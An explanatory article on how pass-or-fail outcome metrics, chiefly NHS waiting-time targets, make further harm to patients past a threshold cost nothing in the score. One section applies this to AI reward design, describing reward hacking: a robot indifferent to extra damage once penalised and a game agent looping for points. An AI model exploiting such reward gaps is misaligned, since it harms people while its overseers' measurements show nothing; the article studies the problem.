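# How outcome metrics make further harm free once a loss has been counted

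## What does it mean for a metric to make further harm free?

A metric is a rule that turns what happened into a score, which somebody uses to judge, pay or train an agent. The agent is whoever or whatever acts under the metric, such as a hospital, a manager or an AI system. Many metrics count successes and failures, which makes performance easy to compare. But once a case counts as a failure, it can often get much worse without changing the score, and an agent that cares only about the score has no reason to prevent that. There are well-documented examples in hospital regulation, and people who design rewards for AI systems face the same problem.

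### Two patients and one bed

Under the four-hour standard, accident and emergency (A&E) departments in England should admit, transfer or discharge at least 95% of patients within four hours of arrival. NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions Monthly Return Definitions* (2020) starts the clock when the patient arrives and stops it when the patient leaves the department. A stay of 04:00:00 meets the standard, while one second more makes it a breach, meaning that it counts as a failure.

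Suppose one bed is free now and another will be free in an hour. Two patients need a bed: A, who has waited 3 hours 50 minutes, and B, who has waited seven hours and is sicker. The department will see 100 patients that day, and five of them, including B, have already breached the four-hour limit. If A gets the first bed, B waits until hour eight, and the day ends with five breaches, so the department meets the 95% standard. If B gets the first bed, A breaches too, and the department misses the standard at 94%. Neither patient's clinical need affects these totals.

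If B were the only patient waiting and a bed were empty, staff could move B at once or an hour later, and the four-hour count would be the same. The metric's basic failure is that B's extra wait doesn't affect the count. When A is also waiting, the metric gives staff a reason to pass B over.

The real return is a little less stark, because NHS England separately counts patients who wait more than 12 hours for admission. This count works as a backstop, a later threshold that makes cases past the first one matter again. But its clock starts only when a clinician decides to admit the patient or when treatment in A&E finishes, whichever is later. If that happened at hour six for B, B would enter the 12-hour count at hour eighteen, so at hour seven, another hour's wait would still not change either count.

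The King's Fund's *What does the NHS England review of waiting times mean*, an analysis from a British health charity, describes the target as "blind" to how long patients wait after a breach, but adds that staff do not simply give up on those patients. Both can be true, because staff may keep trying to treat these patients promptly even though further delay doesn't change the score. Only evidence about actual waits can show how much the scoring affects what staff do.

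### The definition

Let $M$ be the score, $L$ the real harm, and $h$ the history, meaning everything that has happened up to the moment of decision. Action $a$ is free relative to an available alternative $b$ when

$$E[M \mid h, a] = E[M \mid h, b] \quad \text{and} \quad E[L \mid h, a] > E[L \mid h, b].$$

Here $E$ is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. The agent can expect the same score from either action, but $a$ does more damage. Leaving B in the corridor beside an empty bed is a free action relative to moving B into the bed.

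The zero-marginal-cost region is the set of situations in which further harm does not change the score. For B, it begins one second after the four-hour mark and, when the 12-hour count is in force, ends 12 hours after the decision to admit. During that time, B's breach is a booked outcome, a result whose classification later events cannot change.

An action is free only relative to a particular metric. A delay that doesn't change the four-hour count may still cause trouble with inspectors or courts, or weigh on the consciences of staff. Whether the action is free also depends on its indirect effects. B occupies a cubicle and some of a nurse's time, and if that slows down other patients who could still leave within four hours, delaying B lowers the expected score.

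Some delay before the threshold is also free. A patient who leaves at hour two scores the same as one who leaves at hour one, provided the extra hour did not raise the risk of a breach. But the threshold still limits how long that delay can run, whereas it no longer limits B's delay because B has already passed it.

### Harm that used to count

The more familiar complaint about metrics is that they leave things out altogether. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model of this problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In the model, what people value depends on $n$ features of the world, but the proxy, the simplified measure that someone maximises, depends on only $k$ of them, with $k < n$. Neth calls the others "unmentioned features". Because resources are limited, maximising the proxy pushes every unmentioned feature to its lowest possible value. Neth gives the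 example of a university department that maximises its publication count and publishes many variations of one paper, because the count doesn't include originality.

The four-hour count in A&E depends on waiting time, so the hospital has a reason to hurry as a patient's fourth hour runs out. Waiting time is therefore a feature that the proxy mentions. The model that Neth discusses assumes that the proxy strictly improves with every such feature. A pass-or-fail count breaks this assumption, because once a patient has waited more than four hours, waiting longer doesn't change the count.

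This changes what a repair would involve. A department that wants to reward originality needs a new measurement, and probably a contentious one. NHS England already tells hospitals to record how long every patient spends in A&E, so the seven hours are in the database even though the four-hour count leaves out everything after the fourth. The expected pattern of neglect also differs. A metric offers no protection against a harm it never counted, whereas the four-hour target protects patients most just before the threshold and not at all afterwards, so effort is likely to shift from those who have waited longest to those about to breach.

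### Five forms

The same flatness can arise in several ways, and a long wait past a limit is only the easiest to picture.

- A case past its threshold: patient B, for whom hour eight adds nothing to the four-hour count.
- A closed observation window, the window being the period in which events count: US transplant programmes answer for results at 90 days and, among patients who get past 90 days, at one year, according to SRTR, the national transplant registry, so a death in month fourteen touches neither figure.
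- Repeated events that count once: under HHS's *30-day All-Cause Hospital Readmission measure*, from the US health department, three unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days of discharge add one to the count, the same as a single return.
- A case that its label excludes: if A&E staff send a patient to a same-day emergency care unit on arrival, NHS England does not treat the visit as an A&E attendance, and no wait that follows can be a breach.
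- An organisation already at its maximum penalty: CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, which cuts US Medicare payments to hospitals with excess readmissions, caps the cut at 3 percent, so a hospital well past the cap loses nothing more for the next one.

Later harm can go uncounted whether the recorded outcome is a success or a failure. For example, a transplant patient who survives one year counts as a success under a one-year survival metric, and harm to the patient after that does not change the result.

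The forms also differ in how much further harm they make free. A penalty cap applies to a whole organisation, so once a hospital reaches it, every further readmission is free that year. But CMS uses a rolling performance period, so the same readmission may still increase the hospital's penalty in a later year if the hospital has dropped below the cap by then. Other gaps are narrower. Under CDC's *Identifying Healthcare-associated Infections (HAI) for NHSN Surveillance* (2026), the rulebook for reporting infections in US hospitals, hospitals should not report a second infection of the same type within 14 days of the first. After that, infections of that type count again, and infections of a different type count throughout. The same rulebook keeps hospice and palliative patients in the surveillance, which shows that excluding patients by label is the designer's choice.

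### When repair costs points, and when failure is only likely

When further harm is free, the metric gives the agent no reason to cause it or avoid it. Some metrics are worse because they penalise the agent for putting the harm right. Patients in England are promised that planned treatment will start within 18 weeks of a family doctor's referral. In 2015, two of the three measures of this commitment counted only the patients whom a hospital had treated. Keogh (2015), in *Making waiting time standards work for patients*, a letter from the medical director of NHS England to its chief executive, objected that a hospital would get a "black mark" for treating anybody past the limit. On such a measure, a hospital that treated 95 patients on time and five late would score 95%, but it would have scored 100% if it had left those five on the waiting list.

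In the notation above, the harmful action now has the higher expected score, which calls for a stronger remedy than a tie does. When the scores are tied, a doctor's ordinary sense of duty can decide the choice without lowering the hospital's score, but when treatment loses points, the doctor has to act against the metric every time.

The definition also requires strict equality, so the agent must be certain that the case is lost, and agents are often only almost certain. Let $p$ be the probability that prompt attention gets a patient out within four hours, and suppose that without it the patient will certainly breach. Neglecting the patient then lowers the expected number of passes by $p$. For B, $p$ is zero. For a very ill patient who arrived half an hour ago and needs a ward bed in a full hospital, it might be 1 in 20, and for somebody with a sprained ankle, 19 in 20. Neglecting the very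 ill patient is therefore not free, but the same effort raises the expected score nineteen times as much if it goes to the patient with the sprained ankle.

In *Capital Incentive Schemes*, a 2025 paper for the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle see this risk in NHS England's interim goal of 78%, lowered from 95%. A trust, which runs one or more public hospitals, can pursue this lower goal by focusing on quick cases, while patients who would probably breach the threshold anyway may wait more than 12 hours. So the incentive to neglect a patient can begin well before they reach the threshold.

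Near-certain success can have a similar effect. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* that a US heart transplant centre sure of a top rating may take on more risk to increase volume and profit, while other centres turn cautious as a reporting window closes. They find that transplants and acceptances of donor hearts rise in May, just after the April deadline. The rise is small and consistent with centres putting off risky operations until a new window opens, but it provides little evidence about how centres sure of a top rating behave.

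### The same problem for a reward designer

AI developers also write metrics, such as reward functions, which assign a number to what a system did. A system's policy determines which action it takes in each situation it might face, or the probability of each action. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, the reward function scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely.

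Training adjusts an agent's behavior using only its score. Suppose a delivery robot loses ten points if it damages anything during a run. Once it has scraped one parked car, scraping a second doesn't lower its score any further, so however long training continues, the penalty won't make it any more careful after the first scrape. Like a regulator, the robot's designer can't write down everything that matters, so both set a simpler rule in advance for an agent that will adapt to it.

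*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a true objective $r^*$, which nobody observes directly, from a proxy reward $\tilde{r}$, which developers build from human ratings, AI labels or automatic checks. The reward is misspecified if $\tilde{r}$ does not rank the possible outputs in the same order as $r^*$. A free action is a case of this in which the true objective ranks one action above another but the proxy has them tied.

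Two terms from the wider literature will recur. Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Goodhart and, probably earlier, to the social scientist Campbell. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as a policy improving the measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. For example, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a game-playing agent that spins in circles collecting points and never finishes the race.

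Unlike that agent's spinning in circles, which raises the score, a free action leaves the score unchanged, so something else has to lead the agent to the harm. In the hospital it was patient A. For a robot it might be a shorter route past the parked cars, if the reward function also rewards speed. The agent needs no ill will. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), summarising earlier work on reward hacking, locates the gap in the proxy, not in the intentions of whatever optimises it.

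Intentions can still prevent harm that the metric doesn't count, but hospitals and trained policies may well differ here. A nurse who sees B getting worse can act on it even though the four-hour count gives no reason to. A policy that has learned from the reward function alone has no other reason to avoid harming the second car.

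## What happened to patients who had already waited too long for planned treatment in England?

Patients wait weeks or months for planned treatment, such as a hip replacement, compared with hours in A&E. In 1997 the waiting time for planned treatment in England was more than 18 months. In a House of Lords debate, Lord Hunt, a former health minister responsible for targets, credited a target with cutting it to 18 weeks (Hansard, *National Health Service Commissioning Board and Clinical Commissioning Groups*, 2015).

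The NHS first met the 18-week target in 2008, and hospitals were still meeting it in April 2011. But according to Straight Statistics' *The perverse results of the 18-week wait*, 236,155 people were still waiting after 18 weeks that month, including 14,435 who had waited more than a year. Hospitals could still meet the target because it applied only to patients whose treatment had begun.

### Ten long waiters in every hundred

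From 2012 to 2015, England had three versions of the 18-week standard.

| Standard | Whom it covered | What a hospital had to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | Patients who came into hospital for treatment that month, including day cases | 90% had waited no more than 18 weeks |
| Non-admitted | Patients who started treatment that month without a hospital admission | 95% had waited no more than 18 weeks |
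| Incomplete (from 2012) | Everybody still waiting at the end of the month | 92% had waited less than 18 weeks |

Lord Prior, the health minister who answered Lord Hunt in that debate, compared the patients to bus passengers. He said the two older standards measured the people on the bus, while the incomplete standard measures those left at the stop.

Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients a month and has a backlog of 60 people who have waited more than 18 weeks. To meet the admitted standard, it can take at most ten of the 60 each month, and the other 90 places must go to people who have waited less. So the backlog takes six months to clear, even if nobody joins it. If $k$ more patients pass 18 weeks each month, the number of months becomes

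$$\frac{60}{10-k}.$$

If there are five new long waiters a month, clearing the backlog takes a year, and if there are eight, it takes two and a half years. If there are ten, the backlog never shrinks, even though the hospital meets the target every month.

The backlog itself did not lower the hospital's score on this standard, but if the hospital had treated all 60 at once, along with 40 people who had waited less, it would have scored 40%. Findlay (2014), in *England is stuck with complex and perverse waiting times targets*, described the standard as a rule that hospitals must admit nine short waiters for every long waiter they admit. Findlay, who analyses waiting lists for a living, also thought the queue-jumping was unfair to the people who had waited longest.

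The real rule also let hospitals pause a patient's clock if the patient turned down at least two reasonable offers of admission. Findlay estimated that about 10% of patients chose to delay, so a 90% target with pauses was roughly equivalent to an 80% target without them. Findlay considered switching to the 80% target, which would have doubled the number of long waiters a hospital could treat without missing the target. In the example, the hospital could then have treated 20 a month and cleared the backlog in three months.

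Some hospitals treated their long waiters anyway. Portsmouth Hospitals NHS Trust had 1,319 patients in its backlog at the end of March 2011 and agreed to try to clear it. Its board minutes, quoted by Straight Statistics, record a resulting "deterioration in our performance" against the 90% target. Other boards may not have known they had this choice. Findlay looked through the papers on trusts' websites and found that nearly all boards had received figures on whether the trust was meeting the 18-week target, but only about a quarter had seen figures on the people still waiting.

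### Did hospitals leave long waiters in the queue?

Lord Hunt asked the government what evidence it had that hospitals were acting on the perverse incentive. Lord Lansley, who had been health secretary when the incomplete standard came in, pointed to more than 18,000 patients who had waited over a year by the May 2010 election. Lord Prior had "no doubt" that hospitals were managing their lists to fit the nine-to-one rule. But a shortage of surgeons or beds would also produce very long waits, so the 18,000 figure doesn't prove that hospitals were acting on the incentive.

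Hospitals' response to changes in the rules is better evidence. Keogh, whose June 2015 letter complained of the "black mark" for treating a patient who had already waited too long, reported that the number of people waiting more than 18 weeks fell by almost 100,000 in the year after the NHS announced the incomplete standard. According to the Straight Statistics figures, it had fallen by only about 14,000 between April 2009 and April 2011, under the older standards alone. NHS England later temporarily suspended the two older standards so that hospitals could treat long waiters without a penalty, and hospitals treated record numbers of them. Keogh called it "absurd" that the NHS had to suspend its own targets to do the right thing for patients, and recommended abolishing both standards.

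Neither episode had a comparison group, so other changes in those years may explain part of the improvement. The number waiting can also fall without more people being treated, because hospitals "validate" their lists by checking whether each person is still waiting for treatment and removing those who are not. Still, long waiters did better in both episodes, once when hospitals gained something by treating them and again when hospitals no longer lost by doing so.

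The suspension also let every hospital treat long waiters without further penalty, which a failing hospital may already have been able to do. If the penalty for missing the admitted standard didn't grow with the size of the miss, a hospital that was certain to miss it in a given month could treat as many long waiters as it liked and be penalised no more. A flat penalty doesn't deter further harm, but here it also wouldn't have deterred hospitals from treating patients who had already waited too long.

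### Counting the people left at the stop

Suppose 1,000 people are on a hospital's list at the end of the month, and 80 of them have waited more than 18 weeks. The hospital scores exactly 92% on the incomplete standard. If it had treated one more patient who was at week 30, 79 of the remaining 999 would be past the limit, and the score would be 92.09%. If it had instead treated one more patient who was at week 5, 80 of the 999 would be past the limit, and the score would be 91.99%, just short of the standard. Treating long waiters counted against a hospital under the admitted standard, but under the incomplete standard it helps the score most.

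But a patient at week 51 and a patient at week 19 each count as one person past 18 weeks, so treating either one reduces the total by one. If the hospital has only one open slot and gives it to the patient at week 19, the score is the same as if it had treated the patient at week 51. Assuming that the longer wait does more harm, the score doesn't count that additional harm.

Treating a patient who is about to breach helps a hospital meet the incomplete standard as much as treating one who already has. Suppose one patient is at week 40, another will pass 18 weeks before the end of the month, and the hospital has time to treat only one of them. Either way, one long waiter remains. The standard therefore removes the penalty for treating people who have already breached, but it gives hospitals no reason to treat them first. A hospital can do equally well by treating patients just before they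 reach 18 weeks each month, while the same people keep waiting.

Lord Lansley foresaw a related problem. The incomplete standard pools patients who need admission with patients who don't, and the second group is cheaper and simpler to treat. Either a new prescription in an outpatient clinic or a spinal operation can take a long-waiting patient off the list, so a hospital trying to raise its percentage has a reason to prefer the prescription. Lord Prior agreed that the government should watch for this.

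Hospitals can also raise the percentage without treating anybody, because its denominator is the number of people waiting. Findlay noted that some hospitals checked patients' entries only when they passed 18 weeks, which left out-of-date entries among the shorter waits. A hospital with 1,000 real waiters, 90 of them past the limit, scores 91%. If its list also includes 125 people who no longer need treatment and have waited under 18 weeks, it scores 92%.

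A more serious objection concerns urgent patients, most of whom are short waiters because they need treatment soon after referral. The admitted standard required nine short waiters for every long one, which left plenty of room for urgent patients. In *Sir Bruce Keogh simplifies 18-week waits* (2015), an article for surgeons, Findlay described this as a "safety zone" that would disappear with the older standards. Findlay welcomed the reform but warned that once a waiting list grew too long to meet the 18-week limit, hospitals would come under pressure to put long waiters ahead of urgent patients. Findlay proposed agreeing on the largest list each specialty could sustain and accepting breaches above that size.

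In 2014 Findlay had predicted that no government would scrap the older admitted and non-admitted standards. They were tougher than the incomplete standard, so he thought scrapping them would make the NHS appear to be lowering its ambitions, and waits might then actually lengthen. But on 24 June 2015, in NHS England's *Changes to the Referral to Treatment (RTT) operational standards and reporting arrangements* (2015), officials from NHS England and two other national bodies abolished both older standards and ended all sanctions for missing them. They told the local bodies that paid for hospital care to return any money withheld for those failures since April, and planned a larger sanction for missing the incomplete standard. Hospitals still had to report the older figures so that officials could see whether the reform was having side effects.

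### A second limit at one year

The government also added a backstop at 52 weeks, which Lord Lansley called "zero tolerance". No patient should wait more than a year, whatever percentage of the list was under 18 weeks. This gives a hospital a reason to treat a patient at week 51 before one at week 19. The hospital has little reason to hurry for someone who has just passed 18 weeks, because it could wait another month and still have about 29 weeks before the limit.

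The zero-tolerance backstop probably caused little of the fall in year-long waits. By Lord Lansley's account, the number fell from more than 18,000 to the low hundreds after the incomplete standard was introduced, and zero tolerance followed once the number was already down. In November 2015 it was about 800. Some of the fall came before the incomplete standard was introduced in 2012, since the count was already down to 14,435 in April 2011.

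The standard cut the longest waits sharply, which is a little surprising because it counted a 19-week wait the same as a 51-week one. A hospital that cared only about its percentage could have cleared its backlog in any order. Perhaps schedulers took the oldest referrals first once they were no longer penalised for it, which would fit hospital staff's ordinary sense of duty. If so, removing a penalty for doing the right thing can achieve a good deal even when the score gives no extra credit for it.

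A trust that missed the 92% standard could at first lose up to 2.5% of its healthcare income, according to Quinn, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*. Once a trust reached this cap, it could lose no more money, as with the cap on Medicare penalties. In 2016/17 the NHS excused some badly failing trusts that were keeping to local improvement plans, and in 2017/18 it dropped the fines because they were making it harder for trusts to deal with their backlogs. Trusts that missed the standard still faced closer attention from regulators and possibly a lower rating from the hospital inspectorate.

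A zero-tolerance limit on year-long waits gives a hospital a strong reason to treat every patient before the limit. Whether it still has a financial reason to treat a patient quickly after that depends on how the fine is charged. If the hospital pays once, when the patient passes the limit, further delay costs it nothing more. If it pays every month until treatment starts, each further month adds to the cost.

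### A pile-up at 92%

Quinn and colleagues looked for signs that trusts were aiming for the 92% threshold. They used monthly figures from January 2016 to September 2021 for 144 non-specialist acute trusts, which run England's general hospitals. Because of mergers and missing returns, each financial year's data covered between 128 and 139 of these trusts. For each trust and month, they calculated the share of patients on the waiting list who had waited under 18 weeks. They then tested for a threshold effect, which is a cluster of results just on the passing side of a threshold.

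Quinn and colleagues found that in every financial year from 2015/16 to 2019/20, many trusts reported 92% or very slightly more, and far fewer reported figures on either side. If trusts' results had been spread smoothly around 92%, a jump that large would have occurred by chance less than once in a thousand times. The cluster persisted while the typical trust's performance fell from 92% to 85%. It shrank slightly after the fines ended but didn't disappear. The researchers guess that trusts wanted to avoid an unfavourable comparison with their peers, but had no data on motives.

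The pile-up of trusts around 92% disappeared during the pandemic. The typical trust had only 64% of the patients on its list waiting under 18 weeks in 2020/21 and 70% in 2021/22, so hardly any trust was close enough to 92% to aim for it. Trusts may have given up on the target, as Quinn and colleagues suspect of those far below it, but cancelled operations would have removed the pile-up whatever managers wanted. Its disappearance therefore doesn't mean that trusts had gone back to choosing patients by clinical need.

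It is sometimes easy to read too much into the study because the standard has two thresholds, an 18-week limit for a patient and a 92% mark for a trust. The results cluster at the 92% mark, which is good evidence that trusts responded to it. But each data point is a percentage for a whole trust, so it can't show which patients got the appointments.

Quinn and colleagues suggest that trusts may choose patients by the target instead of by need, since the target gives them no reason to treat people who have already passed 18 weeks. The arithmetic doesn't support this for a trust below 92%, because treating a breached patient raises its percentage as much as preventing a new breach. The claim is right for a trust that has already reached 92%, which has nothing more to gain from treating its remaining long waiters, and the sharp drop in results above 92% is consistent with trusts easing off there.

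A pile-up also doesn't have to come from treatment. A trust at 91.8% might run an extra Saturday clinic, validate its list more carefully, or falsify its records, and the published figures would look the same. BMJ Group's *Activity focused on meeting minimum requirement, after which it tails off* (2023) summarises an editorial on the study by Nigel Edwards, then the head of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank. Edwards argued that the best way to meet a target is to redesign the service so that good results follow, and that managers turn to worse methods when demand exceeds capacity or they lack the skills to redesign it.

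### Cancer, and the 104-day review

Patients with suspected cancer have shorter waiting limits. Quinn, Bird and Lilford (2024) ran the same kind of test on three of these limits in *Effect of cancer waiting time standards in the English National Health Service*, using monthly figures from April 2010 to January 2023 for between 151 and 180 trusts a year.

- Two weeks from urgent referral to a first appointment with a specialist, for 93% of patients: a statistically significant pile-up in three of the 13 financial years.
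- 31 days from the decision to treat to the first treatment, for 96%: also three years, but different ones.
- 62 days from urgent referral to the first treatment, for 85%: all 13 years, including the pandemic.

A threshold doesn't always produce a threshold effect. From 2013/14 to 2020/21, NHS contracts set a penalty of £200 per patient for the two-week standard and £1,000 for both the 31-day and 62-day standards, though the NHS suspended the penalties during the pandemic. Because the last two standards carried the same fine, its size can't fully explain why some thresholds produce the effect and others don't.

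The number of patients a trust could treat late while still meeting the target may matter more. In most years the typical trust treated 98% or 99% of patients within 31 days, comfortably above the 96% target. On the 62-day standard, its performance fell from 88% to 64% by 2022/23, against a target of 85%. The 62-day pathway also includes the first appointment, the tests and the decision to treat, which gives a hospital several chances to speed up care for a patient who is running late. Quinn, Bird and Lilford offer these explanations as hypotheses. They also concede that a pile-up could be harmless if care was improving for all patients, and they call for randomised trials of different target designs.

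The 62-day standard is the more worrying design for patients who have already waited past the limit. Like the old admitted standard, it covers only patients who start treatment in a given month, so someone still waiting on day 70 doesn't count as a failure until treatment starts. The £1,000 penalty was also the same whether treatment started on day 63 or day 163. A hospital can't easily leave a cancer untreated for good, so it can only postpone the failure. But a longer delay doesn't worsen its score, and it may seriously harm the patient.

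The NHS did add a backstop for very long cancer waits. In October 2015, Watson, Simpson and Sewell-Jones (2015) wrote *Improving and sustaining cancer performance* on behalf of NHS England and two other national bodies, and attached NHS England's policy *Managing long waiting cancer patients* (2015). Under that policy, hospitals should review the case of any cancer patient who waits 104 days or more from referral to first treatment, looking for potential harm. The 104-day threshold has no clinical meaning, and NHS England chose it because it suited the reporting system that held the data.

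A review puts less pressure on a hospital than a second target would. It takes up staff time and may embarrass the hospital, so letting a patient's wait reach day 104 now has some consequence. But a review doesn't change the 62-day percentage, and a patient at day 80 benefits only insofar as the hospital wants to avoid a review later.

Very long waits still became more common. The Independent, a British newspaper, reported that 4.1% of patients waited at least 104 days after an urgent referral in 2017/18, and that the share had reached 11.6% by the opening quarter of 2022/23. Cancer Research UK's *Cancer waiting times*, which describes the charity's analysis with the national disease registry, gives a similar figure of more than one in ten for April to September 2022. The charity's *Why a focus on waiting time targets may neglect the poorest* (2024) reports that patients in the most deprived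 fifth of areas were a third more likely to wait that long than patients in the least deprived fifth. It attributes much of the delay to shortages of staff and equipment.

These figures begin after the backstop was in place and run through the pandemic, so they can't show how many patients would have waited 104 days without it, but they show that reviews were too weak to keep the number down when capacity ran short.

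In September 2026, 70.7% of patients started cancer treatment within the 62-day standard, according to EconoTimes' *NHS England's 62-Day Cancer Treatment Rate Falls to 70.7%* (2026). Every trust is supposed to reach 80% by March 2027.

### The 18-week standard in late 2026

The incomplete standard is still the official measure, but the NHS hasn't met it for around a decade. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Surgery*, ministers have promised to return to 92% by March 2029. They also set an interim goal of 65% for March 2026, with an improvement of at least 5% from every trust. The result for that month was 65.3%, on a list of 7.11 million, according to NHS England's *Integrated performance report* (2026). One national figure can't show whether trusts' results clustered just above the target, though a result this close to it is suspicious given their record at 92%.

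The national goal for 2026/27 is 70%, according to NHS Providers, which represents trusts. Individual trusts have to improve by at least 7% or reach at least 65%, according to The PSC, a consultancy. NHS England's *Proposed changes to the NHS Standard Contract for 2026/27* (2025) set out a plan for each hospital's contract to include a locally agreed target for improving the share of patients waiting no more than 18 weeks. A trust at 50% now has a target it might reach, which should give it more reason to work on its backlog than the distant 92% target did. But the target still measures the same share, so the trust gains equally from treating someone at week 19 and someone at week 51.

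Progress has since stalled. In July 2026 the list stood at 7.3 million, of which 65.4% had waited up to 18 weeks, according to NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026). That leaves about 2.5 million waits of more than 18 weeks, over ten times the number in April 2011. NHS England says it is on track for this year's goals. The Institute for Government judges in *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) that the government is unlikely to achieve any of its goals for the NHS.

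The Health Foundation, a think tank, projects that 92% of patients will be treated within 35 weeks by 2029 if recent trends continue, as Kirby (2026) reports in *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target*. A patient who waited the full 35 weeks would spend the last 17 past the 18-week limit, where further waiting does not change the 18-week count.

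## Do emergency departments neglect patients once the four-hour limit has passed?

In A&E the limit is hours instead of weeks, and a long wait can kill. The government introduced the four-hour target in 2004, requiring hospitals to meet it for 98% of patients, and lowered the requirement to 95% in 2010. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), the NHS last met the 95% standard over a full year in 2013-14. Performance fell to 70.8% in 2022-23, then rose to 74.9% by 2025-26.

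The formal standard is still 95%, but since 2023 NHS England has set lower interim goals. These were 76% for March 2024 and 78% for both March 2025 and March 2026, and the next is an average of 85% by 2028-29. The NHS reached 77.1% in March 2026.

### What a 78% goal lets a hospital ignore

In 2025-26 people made 28 million visits to A&E, and 4.8 million of those visits ended with the patient needing a hospital bed. Under a 95% standard, at most 1.4 million visits can last more than four hours, so at least 3.4 million of the patients who need a bed must get one within that time. Under a 78% goal, about 6.2 million visits can last more than four hours, which is more than the 4.8 million that ended with the patient needing a bed. The NHS could keep every patient who needed a bed waiting past four hours and still meet the goal, as long as 94% of the other patients left on time.

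A single hospital usually has less room than this, because the national count includes about 10 million visits to minor injury units and similar centres, where nearly everybody leaves on time. Major departments, which take the most serious cases, had 17.1 million visits. If all 4.8 million patients who needed a bed came through major departments, they made up 28% of visits there. A hospital with only a major department could then meet the 78% goal even if more than three quarters of the patients who needed a bed stayed past four hours.

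Some hospital trusts get credit for patients whom other providers treat quickly. For its 2024/25 performance awards, NHS England added visits to nearby minor units to the local hospital trust's figures. Boothman and colleagues found that this raised one trust's share of patients dealt with within four hours from 65.8% to 83.3%. That put it above the 78% threshold, even though about a third of its own patients had waited longer than four hours.

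Hospitals are not this selective. There were about 7 million breaches in 2025-26, so at least 2.2 million of them involved patients who didn't need a bed. But to get from 74.9% to 78%, the NHS had to turn about 870,000 breaches into passes, and those 2.2 million were the obvious place to look. *Road to Recovery*, a briefing from the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, calls these patients "quick wins". The target therefore gives hospitals an incentive to focus on them, but these figures don't show whether that has lengthened waits for patients who need a bed.

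### The rush before four hours

Hospitals hurry as the limit approaches. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 major emergency departments in England between April 2011 and March 2013, and found that the number of patients leaving rose sharply just before four hours. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target of 95% of patients leaving within four hours in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed longer, more than twice what it earned from the average A&E patient. The fine was the same whether the patient left a minute late or eight hours late.

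The target began everywhere at once, and there were no systematic records of waits before it, so the researchers had no comparison group. They used a bunching method instead:

1. Count how many patients leave in each ten-minute interval after arrival.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these counts, leaving out the stretch from 180 to 400 minutes, where the target might have changed them.
3. Extend the curve across the gap, as an estimate of when patients would have left without the deadline.
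4. Compare it with the real counts. There are too many patients just before 240 minutes and too few after it, and the researchers chose 400 minutes as the end of the gap because the surplus and the shortfall balance there.

By this estimate, the target shortened waits by 21 minutes, or 8%, for patients in that stretch. Patients who left within the limit only because of the target left an average of 59 minutes sooner than they otherwise would have.

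Deaths are harder to compare, because the patients whom staff hurried out might have been sicker or healthier than the rest. Gruber and colleagues therefore adjusted for the change in who left before four hours. They found that deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, though the reduction shrank to about 3% after a year. They estimated that 17,800 people in 2012/13 survived for at least 30 days because of the target. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients, often for little further treatment, which raised total costs by about 5%.

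The target seems to have saved lives by shortening waits rather than by increasing admissions. Patients with the most serious diagnoses had the largest cuts in waiting time and the largest falls in deaths, but their admissions rose no more than other patients' did. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but saved about as many lives. Deaths from cancer, which an hour more or less in A&E should hardly affect, did not fall significantly.

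This is the strongest evidence that the four-hour target did good, and it suggests that a crude threshold can be better than none. But it provides very little evidence about patients whom staff didn't get out within four hours. The method assumes that the target has no effect on anybody who waits more than 400 minutes, so it couldn't detect whether the target led a hospital to leave a patient waiting from hour seven to hour ten.

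That assumption could also lead the researchers to overstate the target's benefit. They used patients who stayed past the limit to estimate what would have happened to those who left before it. If hospitals neglected the late patients and more of them died, leaving on time would look safer than it was. The researchers checked that the two groups had similar ages and predicted death rates, which addresses how ill the patients were when they arrived but not how well staff looked after them once they were late. The cancer result doesn't rule out neglect either, because neglect would also harm stroke patients more than cancer patients.

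One of the study's side tests comes closer to answering this question. It measured how much each group of people already waiting delayed new patients who were likely to stay between three and four hours. The delay jumped at the four-hour mark, which suggests that staff took time away from new arrivals to get patients out before the deadline. But the test doesn't follow patients after they pass the limit.

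Conditions have also changed since 2013. A typical department then had only three or four patients nearing the limit at a time, and about as many doctors on shift, so a doctor rarely had to choose between them. Today far more patients are past the limit and competing for doctors' time with those about to reach it. Patient Safety Learning's *'Four-hour rush' continuing at top A&Es* summarises an analysis by the trade journal HSJ, which found that many trusts, including some of the best performers, were still dealing with large numbers of patients in the last ten minutes before the limit.

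### What happens to the patients who breach

The National Audit Office reports that the share of patients who spend 12 hours or more in A&E has risen from about 3% before the pandemic to about 10% in 2025-26. It estimates that 1.2 million patients waited between 12 and 24 hours in 2025 and more than 500,000 waited longer, although nobody has validated the data on 24-hour waits. Official statisticians have found that people who wait 12 hours are twice as likely to die within 30 days of leaving as people who wait two hours.

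In 2024, 41% of patients waited longer than the four-hour limit and 10.5% waited at least 12 hours, according to RCEM. So about one in four patients who passed the limit went on to wait 12 hours. Among patients who passed the limit, those who needed a bed were always more likely to reach 12 hours, and RCEM reports that this likelihood has tripled in the last few years. Patients waiting for admission accounted for two thirds of all 12-hour waits in 2024.

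Older patients wait longest. The Nuffield Trust's *Over 2 in 5 of most elderly patients wait over 12 hours* (2026) found that 43% of admitted patients over 80 waited more than 12 hours in 2025, compared with 19% of those aged 21 to 30. Because both figures cover only admitted patients, the gap can't be simply because older people need beds more often.

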